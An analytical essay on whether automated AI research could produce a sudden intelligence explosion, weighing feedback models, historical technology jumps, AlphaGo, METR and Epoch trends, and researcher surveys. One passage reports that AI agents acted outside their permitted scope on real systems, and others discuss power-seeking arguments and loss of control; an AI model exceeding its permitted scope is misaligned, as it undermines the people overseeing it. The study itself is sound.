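In its summary, the research organisation Forethought gives about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from software and hardware in a recent year. Three years of progress in one would put AI two years ahead of the old trend, and ten would put it nine years ahead. A two-year jump might not count as a discontinuity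 by a strict standard.

The larger outcomes would be hard to mistake for ordinary progress. One scenario in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After a million-fold improvement, there are 30 million AI researchers, which are far more capable and think 120 times as fast as a person.

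Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The limit to software is especially uncertain, because they estimated it mainly by asking people for their guesses. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that the true range of uncertainty was much wider than they had assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the limit could also be lower than they assumed, early fizzles would presumably be more likely too.

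### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the feedback. They ask when AI would bring about a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster without more human researchers or computing power. They point out that fully automated research isn't enough for this, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

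They follow one loop. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models contribute more to research, and research produces better algorithms. To measure how strong each link is, they use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the links gives the strength of the loop, and the acceleration sustains itself if

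(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and effort triple every year, so the return is 1.

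To estimate how algorithms affect capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Models score about 6.5 points higher when trained with 2.7 times as much computing power. Better algorithms should have the same effect, since they let developers do more with the same computers. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to meet this threshold.

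The actual effect seems smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, partly because research needs more than human labour.

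At 9 per cent per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. If we use this value as r in the feedback model, one improvement would become about 2.3. This is already a large contribution to progress, but it depends on people continuing to add more effort and computing power.

The conclusion depends a great deal on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, and each gives a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

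| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of a model's development | 13% |
| 10 times | All of a model's development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent would be enough. But if AI has only doubled the engineers' productivity, the top of the range in another survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4 per cent per point, below every threshold in the table. Research effort has also probably been growing faster than threefold, because companies now use far more computing power to run coding agents. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again.

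So it seems more likely than not that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though the margin is well within the error of the estimates. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' capabilities, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop is also getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If each new model adds a little more to research than the last, the loop's strength could pass 1 without any company making an unusual decision. Growth would then start to speed up by itself, slowly at first.

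### Computing power and temporary spurts

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If a company had ten times as many automated researchers but no more computers, many of those researchers would be waiting to run their experiments.

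A lack of computing power could also limit what good ideas achieve. Many past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show the possible effect:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 2,000, leaves capability at 100. Beyond that point, however quickly automated researchers improved the algorithms, capability would not rise until someone built more computers.

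Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than that. Researchers may also have developed methods suited to ever larger computers because they kept getting larger computers. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need larger computers. The workarounds that Eth and Davidson have in mind might therefore help, but nobody has tested how much they could achieve.

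AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that take ten hours each, and agents make one of them 100 times faster. The total falls from 20 hours to 10.1. Further work on the faster process can save at most another six minutes, so progress stalls until someone improves the slower one. Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts" very likely. Someone who saw only the first few months of a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

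Several well-known researchers have observed that AI agents can now contribute to research by themselves, but pick only the low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares these agents to robots in an orchard. A robot with a short arm may clear the lower branches in an afternoon and then have nothing left to do. A better AI model is like a longer arm, so each release might bring another quick round of research gains.

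An acceleration could also stay narrow if agents become extremely good at work that a program can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at work that depends on taste or on experience in a particular business. AI research might then advance quickly while most of the economy changed slowly. But a narrow system could also discover a method of learning that works in every field, such as a practical way to learn after release, which would broaden the acceleration.

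Revenue creates a slower feedback loop. More capable AI earns companies more money, which they spend on computers and data that make the next models more capable. This loop can add to the feedback from research, and in principle it could sustain an acceleration even if the research loop stayed below 1. But data centres take time to build, and local opposition has already stopped some of them.

It is still unclear to what extent computing power limits automated research, because attempts to estimate this from past spending were inconclusive. The best test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, but it would be expensive. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If twice the researchers would add almost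 nothing, a large supply of automated researchers probably wouldn't help much either.

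## Do the measured trends show a jump?

A model of feedback can produce a sudden jump, a steady acceleration or a spurt that fades, depending on the values researchers choose. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often jumps happen, and researchers now have enough measurements of AI to check whether one has already happened there.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers gathered candidates, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others. For each one they chose a measure (pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, for example), found historical figures, and decided whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential. Then they calculated how many years ahead of that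 trend each new record came.

The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new record departed from it.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends. Twenty had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and twelve (32 per cent) had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these large, robust jumps. One was the development of the nuclear bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

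Another was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. If the Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it couldn't fly anywhere near 1,600 miles, so years of gradual improvement in aeroplane speed didn't shorten the crossing until planes had the range to make it. AI agents could likewise improve gradually for years, then show a sudden jump in what they do unsupervised once they are reliable enough to leave alone.

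The size of a jump also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. But it transmitted so slowly that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The 32 per cent probably overstates the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because the researchers picked trends in which they expected to find jumps. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this bias by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Its author judged, mostly from the Wikipedia entry for each technology, that 12 of the 50 had made a big jump, and guessed that a third of those would also pass the test for large and robust jumps, which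 would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that even this might be too high. Some of the 50 entries are fields as broad as robotics, which count if any one of their many technologies jumped. So large jumps in a particular technology seem unusual but not extremely rare. Grace had expected to find fewer of them before doing the research.

The yearly rate is much lower. On average, a trend in the study had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year. But AI has a great many measures. If somebody tracked 100 independent ones for ten years at that rate, the chance of at least one large jump would be

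1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A spectacular jump on a single test is therefore weak evidence that AI as a whole has reached a turning point. (Real tests aren't independent, and the rate comes from trends that the researchers picked for their jumps, so the true chance could be quite a bit lower.)

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found a fairly sharp change in that rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material put the record 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect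 faster progress afterwards.

The study included two AI trends and found no ten-year jump in either. Ratings of the best chess program rose so regularly between 1984 and 2018 that a four-year jump in 2008 is noticeable, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. AlexNet, a neural network that made a famous advance in image recognition in 2012, was at most a few years ahead of trend, but the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison.

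### AlphaGo and the choice of a baseline

Go isn't among the 38 trends, although *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* records that AI Impacts had listed it as a particularly important case to check. People also argue about Go more than any other case. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo was a clear jump. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

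AlphaGo surprised some people who had followed the progress of Go programs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that these programs had been gaining about one dan, or rank, a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later, about eight years ahead of that estimate.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years. He was off by one year, as Brundage points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. Progress slowed after Yamashita's forecast, then sped up again in the months before AlphaGo's first victories became public, when other teams also began using neural networks. One of Facebook's programs gained two or three ranks in a few months. AlphaGo's success in 2016 would have been a big surprise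 to someone who extrapolated from the slowdown, but not to someone who did so in 2011.

Brundage's main objection is that AlphaGo had far more computing power than its rivals. Its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (chips suited to running neural networks). Crazy Stone, a leading rival, used fewer than 48 ordinary processors and no graphics processors. DeepMind also tested a small AlphaGo with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor. Brundage thought this version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of another program, Zen.

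Adding hardware took AlphaGo from an Elo rating of about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that exponential growth in hardware brought only roughly linear growth in AlphaGo's rating. Even so, one large hardware purchase can produce several years' worth of progress without any new ideas. If each doubling of hardware adds 50 points, and the best programs normally gain 100 points a year, a company that uses 64 times the usual hardware (six doublings) gains 300 points at once, or three years of normal progress.

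DeepMind also put 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook. Brundage still found AlphaGo impressive. He thought it might be a few years ahead of the trend for small teams with small computers, but he wasn't sure it was ahead of any trend that accounted for money and staff.

The choice of rating scale can also make progress look very different. A post by Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, describes ExpElo, an alternative to Elo that replaces each rating with its exponential. ExpElo makes exactly the same predictions as Elo, using the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either scale.

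For example, a program's Elo rating might rise from 2,000 to 2,400 over four years and then reach 3,200 in the fifth. It had been gaining 100 points a year, so it is now 700 points, or seven years, ahead of trend. The same ratings can be converted to an exponential scale, where 2,000 becomes 1, 2,400 becomes 10, and 3,200 becomes 1,000. Someone who expects progress to follow a straight line on that scale would predict a gain of 2.25 in the fifth year, so the actual gain of 990 would look like a jump of about 440 years. Someone who expects exponential growth on that scale would get seven years again. A report of a jump therefore needs to include the curve that its author expected progress to follow.

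Over a long enough period, the jump nearly disappears. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first attempt at a Go program to 1968, beginner-level play to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017. Programs therefore took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, although the last part of the climb went quickly. (The early ratings are poor, so nobody can say much about the rate of progress in the first decades.)

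In the debate described in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that AlphaGo came as a surprise because too few people had cared about Go programs for progress to be smooth. He expected far fewer such surprises in a world that invests hundreds of billions of dollars or more in AI. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that a smooth line through the ratings hides a change of method. The older method, which used search without neural networks, had stagnated, and in 2021 it was still far weaker than the human champions. In his view, the trend continued only because somebody found a new method in time.

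I think Gwern is right that trends don't continue by themselves, but that doesn't mean AlphaGo was a jump. It was probably several years ahead of the recent trend on unadjusted ratings, and extra hardware and staff account for a good part of that lead.

More important for the claim about self-teaching, the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned from human games, so any jump it made still depended on human examples. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them, came a year and a half later and raised the rating much less than AlphaGo Master had.

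### Recent scores rise faster, without a break

The AI industry now invests on the scale that Christiano had in mind, so recent measurements are a fair test of his view. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its Capabilities Index on many tests, so a jump on any one of them has little effect on the index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

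The scores of four leading OpenAI models, from several Epoch pages, give a rough picture:

| Model | Release | Score | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

At 15 points a year, a model released 13 months after GPT-5 should have scored about 166. Astra scored 167, less than a month ahead of the new trend. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, the expected score would have been just under 159, putting Astra about one year ahead. So the slope clearly changed, but there was no jump between these models. Using data up to the beginning of September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster rate seems to have been fairly steady.

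It is harder to say whether the slope changed suddenly. Epoch fitted one straight line before April 2024 and a steeper one after it, but a gradual bend would fit the four models in the table about equally well. Four points are too few to show which is right, and small differences between editions of Epoch's tables would change the rates.

The change came at about the time companies began using much more reinforcement learning to train language models on problems that a machine can check, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Supporters of the claim could reasonably point to this timing, but companies were also spending far more on computing power, and the index can't separate the two causes.

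### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress by how long the tasks are that a model can do. It records how long skilled people take over a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt them. It then fits a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

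*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, reports that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time falls to 131 days if the trend starts in 2023, and to 89 days if it starts in 2024. Since the 196-day figure includes the recent fast years, the doubling time before 2024 must have been longer than that. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are closer to four months, so 89 days may be slightly too short.

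This faster growth matters a great deal even without a jump. Doubling every 89 days gives about eight doublings in two years, while doubling every 196 days gives fewer than four. At the slower rate, models would need about 2.4 more years to reach the same level, even though no single release is far ahead of the one before it.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours, or 1.75 doublings more. At the slower rate, six months would have brought 0.93 doublings. The excess is worth a little over five months of progress at that rate, and at the 89-day rate there is no excess at all. (In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a fifth. The GPT-5 figure comes from before the correction, so the true gain may be somewhat larger.)

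Doubling times that shrink as the starting date gets later could mean that progress sped up once, around 2024, or that it has been speeding up all along. Grace had the same difficulty with ships. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and if ships in general followed it, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

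AI Impacts' ten-year standard isn't much use here, because ten years of doubling every 196 days would multiply the horizon by about 400,000. To count as even a moderate jump, a model that followed Opus 4.6 would have to succeed at tasks that take a person thousands of years. At this pace, a jump of one or two years of progress would already be important.

METR probably couldn't measure even that at present. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has too few long ones. A one-year jump at the slower rate would take a 12-hour model to about 44 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR could report only a horizon of at least 16 hours. Its data show no jump up to early 2026 and aren't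 enough to tell whether there has been one since.

### How long people leave an agent alone

A time horizon doesn't measure how much people are involved. If an agent fails at half of its tasks, someone still has to find out which ones. To see whether people are becoming less involved, researchers have to look at how people use these systems.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, reports how long the company's programming agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped and returned control to the user. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

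That growth was fairly smooth across model releases. If the models' ability were the only limit, the times should have gone up in steps when better models came out. Users' trust and habits presumably matter too. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had stopped approving every action but still watched the agent and stepped in when something went wrong.

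This looks like the gradual withdrawal of human involvement that sceptics of a turning point expect. But it concerns only the approval of actions, mostly in ordinary programming, where mistakes are often easy to undo. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had acted outside their permitted scope on real systems. These incidents are relevant if "turning point" means a loss of control, but they aren't evidence of a jump in performance.

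OpenAI's figures relate more directly to the work that might drive recursive self-improvement. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 report, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

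According to Help Net Security's account of the results, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The total number of successes at this length is therefore more than twice the number agents achieved without help. The figure shows that agents couldn't yet be left alone on tasks this long, but it doesn't show how much work people did, since an intervention might be a one-line hint or an hour of repairs.

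### From under 1 to 26 per cent in six months

The fastest change in any of these measures is in Anthropic's research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If a rapid change in who does the work were enough to count as a turning point, this would be the best candidate so far.

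There are reasons to be cautious about the number. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, and a model might overrate work done by a model. People also supervised the work, so "led" doesn't mean "did alone". And a share like this can rise quickly when the underlying change is small. Suppose Claude contributes 45 per cent of the effort on a large group of projects, and a project counts as led by Claude at 50 per cent. If a slightly better model raises Claude's contribution to 55 per cent, the whole group counts as led by Claude within weeks. We don't know whether anything like this happened at Anthropic, but it would be worth checking before treating the rise as a break.

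The pace of research didn't rise to match AI's fast-growing share of the work. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own rate of progress. The writer Ramez Naam makes this mismatch his main criticism in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The leading score on Epoch's index was rising at about the same rate in 2026 as in 2025, which is consistent with his argument.

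Naam is right about the measurements so far. But the bottleneck arithmetic for a partly automated project gives a reason not to expect a doubling yet. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work in no time at all and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times

as fast. Real agents take time, need supervision and compete for computers, so the actual gain should be smaller. A gain of 10 or 20 per cent would be very hard to see in the scores of a few models a year. Those scores also lag behind, because Anthropic began work on many of the models it released in 2026 before Claude was leading much of anything.

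The share of code that AI writes can also rise faster than the pace of research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Writing code is only one part of research, and engineers still have to decide what to build, check the results and wait for experiments to finish.

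Naam's case would be much stronger if Anthropic's index reached 50 or even 90 per cent and progress still didn't speed up. That would suggest either that researchers were mostly waiting for computers, or that Claude was leading the parts of the work that mattered least.

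## What do AI researchers expect?

We can't tell from measurements up to 2026 what will happen once AI leads most AI research, so people also ask AI researchers what they expect. Nobody seems to have surveyed them on whether systems that teach themselves will mark a turning point. But researchers have answered several related questions, and their answers depend a good deal on how the questions were asked.

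### Two views from before ChatGPT

In February and March 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers. Gates picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences in 2021, and the other five came by recommendation. At some point in the conversation, 75 per cent thought that people would eventually build AI with abilities as general as a person's, while 22 per cent thought it would never happen. In the first group, 32 per cent expected it within 50 years and 40 per cent in 50 to 200 years. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

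Gates mainly asked researchers whether and when such AI would come, not how suddenly. Gates also described an argument that a highly capable AI would have reasons to protect itself and gain power whatever its goal. One of the two most common objections was that people or other AI systems would oversee it. Researchers who raised this objection presumably didn't expect human involvement to end altogether.

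These percentages are rough because Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested, and one person sorted most of the answers into categories without anyone else fully checking them.

David Duvenaud gave Gates a more detailed forecast that February. He thought that in five or ten years, expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well. Companies would then have a strong incentive to make them cheaper. After another five or ten years, AI would be using as much computing power as the brains of the 10,000 most influential people, and "then everything will change really quickly". He called this vague and said it might well take ten or twenty years longer.

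Duvenaud forecast that the sudden change would come from a falling price, without any new way of learning. If an AI lawyer costs $1,000 an hour and the price halves every year, it will cost $125 after three years, and firms will have little reason to switch from a human lawyer who costs $100. A year later it will cost $62.50, and they will have a strong reason to switch. Duvenaud has since put more weight on gradual change. In 2025, he and five other researchers argued that people could lose their influence over the economy and government bit by bit, without any sudden takeover.

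Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, was much more sceptical in 2017. According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017), he expected machines to match human intelligence eventually, but only after many more breakthroughs. He didn't think deep neural networks and reinforcement learning could reach that level without a better understanding of intelligence. These methods had turned out more brittle than he expected, and the published results he tried to reproduce often depended on getting several settings just right. He also thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity that more computing power would simply increase.

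It is hard to say how well Littman's view has held up. Neural networks and reinforcement learning have achieved a great deal since 2017, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was only a month old when he spoke, and he could fairly count it as one of the missing breakthroughs. His view also fits either side of the dispute about sudden change, because no single breakthrough may look decisive if many are missing, while the discovery of the last one could bring a jump if only one is.

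### An even chance of an explosion

AI Impacts has come closest to surveying researchers about sudden change. It gave them an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that this was broadly correct. Fifty-four per cent chose that answer or a higher one, compared with 51 per cent in 2016. (That isn't a majority who believe the argument, since it includes everyone who was undecided.)

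AI Impacts also asked about a more gradual change. The median respondent gave an 80 per cent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

For the pace of progress to rise tenfold, it has to grow by 58 per cent a year over five years (1.58⁵ ≈ 10), but only 8 per cent a year over thirty. So researchers were fairly confident that advanced AI would greatly speed up progress, but divided about whether the speed-up would be abrupt. The two questions start from slightly different conditions, so the comparison is inexact, but it is the best evidence available on whether a large group of researchers expects the change to be abrupt or gradual.

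Respondents to an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), had similar expectations. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and expected machines far beyond human ability to follow in less than thirty years.

### Fifty-six years from a change of wording

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the year by which respondents thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of arriving:

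| Survey | Year with a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The later date makes little sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of writing code or reading scans when asked about tasks, but of nurses and plumbers when asked about occupations. If a change of wording can move a date by 56 years, a difference of a few points on the explosion question doesn't mean much.

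AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

### Would removing people matter?

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked more directly about human involvement. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, eleven of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, ever faster, until the process "no longer requires human intervention".

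Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, most often because of limited computing power.

Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects. Most of the researchers at AI companies thought ordinary improvements would be enough to get there, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Exceptions included a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work.

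Two scientists at leading AI companies also disagreed with each other about whether the change would be sudden or gradual. One thought a model reaches a "bootstrapping level" when it can judge its own answers well enough to learn from them. This scientist expected that human time, now a severe constraint on progress, "will drop out" then. The other objected to the "all or nothing view" in which somebody one day gets self-improvement working, and found the change "much more gradual". A third thought AI might reach a threshold, such as automated research, that turned out to be "not that big of a deal".

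The first of these is close to the claim about self-teaching systems. Its weakness is that judging answers takes different abilities for different kinds of work. Code is easy to check, but even experienced researchers often misjudge which ideas will matter. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. If models learn to judge code this year and research ideas five years later, coding will stop needing human time years before choosing research ideas does.

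The same scientist wanted to watch for when AI could do tasks that take a person 40 hours, which was then perhaps five doublings in task length away. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was fewer than two doublings away, but METR's current tasks are too short to show when AI passes 40 hours.

Outsiders might also miss a turning point because companies may not release their best research systems. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep these systems for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release the systems publicly. Progress that looked gradual to a company's staff could then look sudden to everyone else.

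Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom came through personal contacts or other participants' suggestions. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to accept. The interviewers also brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, before asking whether participants expected an explosion. That may have made an explosion easier to imagine. Circumstances on both sides could explain the split between companies and universities. Company researchers see new systems early, but their employers need investors. Academics said their own culture rewards scepticism.

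### Has it already happened?

A small poll from October 2026 came closest to the wording of the claim. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with less human intervention. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 26.2 per cent thought such AI already existed and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years. Only 2.9 per cent thought it would never come.

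The 26.2 per cent represents 27 people. Even with a random sample, the true figure could easily be between 18 and 35 per cent. "Reduced" is also an easy standard to meet. Anthropic's research arguably meets it already, since Claude helps to build the next Claude and people do less of the work than they did. Anyone who thinks this kind of self-improvement has begun must also think either that its start was easy to miss or that the important moment comes later.

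In the same small poll, 52.4 per cent of respondents thought that general AI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, which was part of the view Littman had expressed nine years earlier.

Worry about AI is a poor guide to whether researchers expect a sudden change. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. They could want that because they fear an intelligence explosion or because they fear a slow, quiet loss of control. Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of the view that change will be gradual, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

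### The case made by 22 authors

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a sudden change should be taken seriously. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They describe an intelligence explosion as years of progress squeezed into months or less, a "qualitative shift" from the fast but largely steady progress of recent years. They don't think AI has reached the threshold for such an explosion, but they consider it likely that newer systems are getting close.

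Their calculation starts at the point where AI does all the research on AI software:

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β)

A is the quality of the software, λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Better software means more or better automated researchers, so if λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the last.

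Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the fifth takes about six weeks and the ninth about two weeks. After about 17 months, AI is progressing ten times as fast as at the start.

In this calculation, the pace rises smoothly for a year and a half, though most people would still call that sudden. Because the calculation begins with full automation, it can't show whether people would leave the work all at once or over a decade.

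The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. In two of the three research areas, the plausible range for λ ÷ β includes values below 1. If the ratio were 0.8, with β unchanged, progress would slow, with each doubling taking 15 per cent longer than the last. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

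Another of their calculations gives a reason to expect an abrupt start. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 on a researcher's day of work:

10¹³ ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

They allow for a tenfold error either way. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so running copies of the first AI as good as a top researcher would multiply the workforce enormously, assuming they cost no more to run than today's systems. If Duvenaud was right that the first capable systems will be expensive, and they cost a thousand times as much, OpenAI could run 20,000 of them, and more as the price fell. Much of the disagreement about how sudden the change would be depends on that price, which nobody knows yet.

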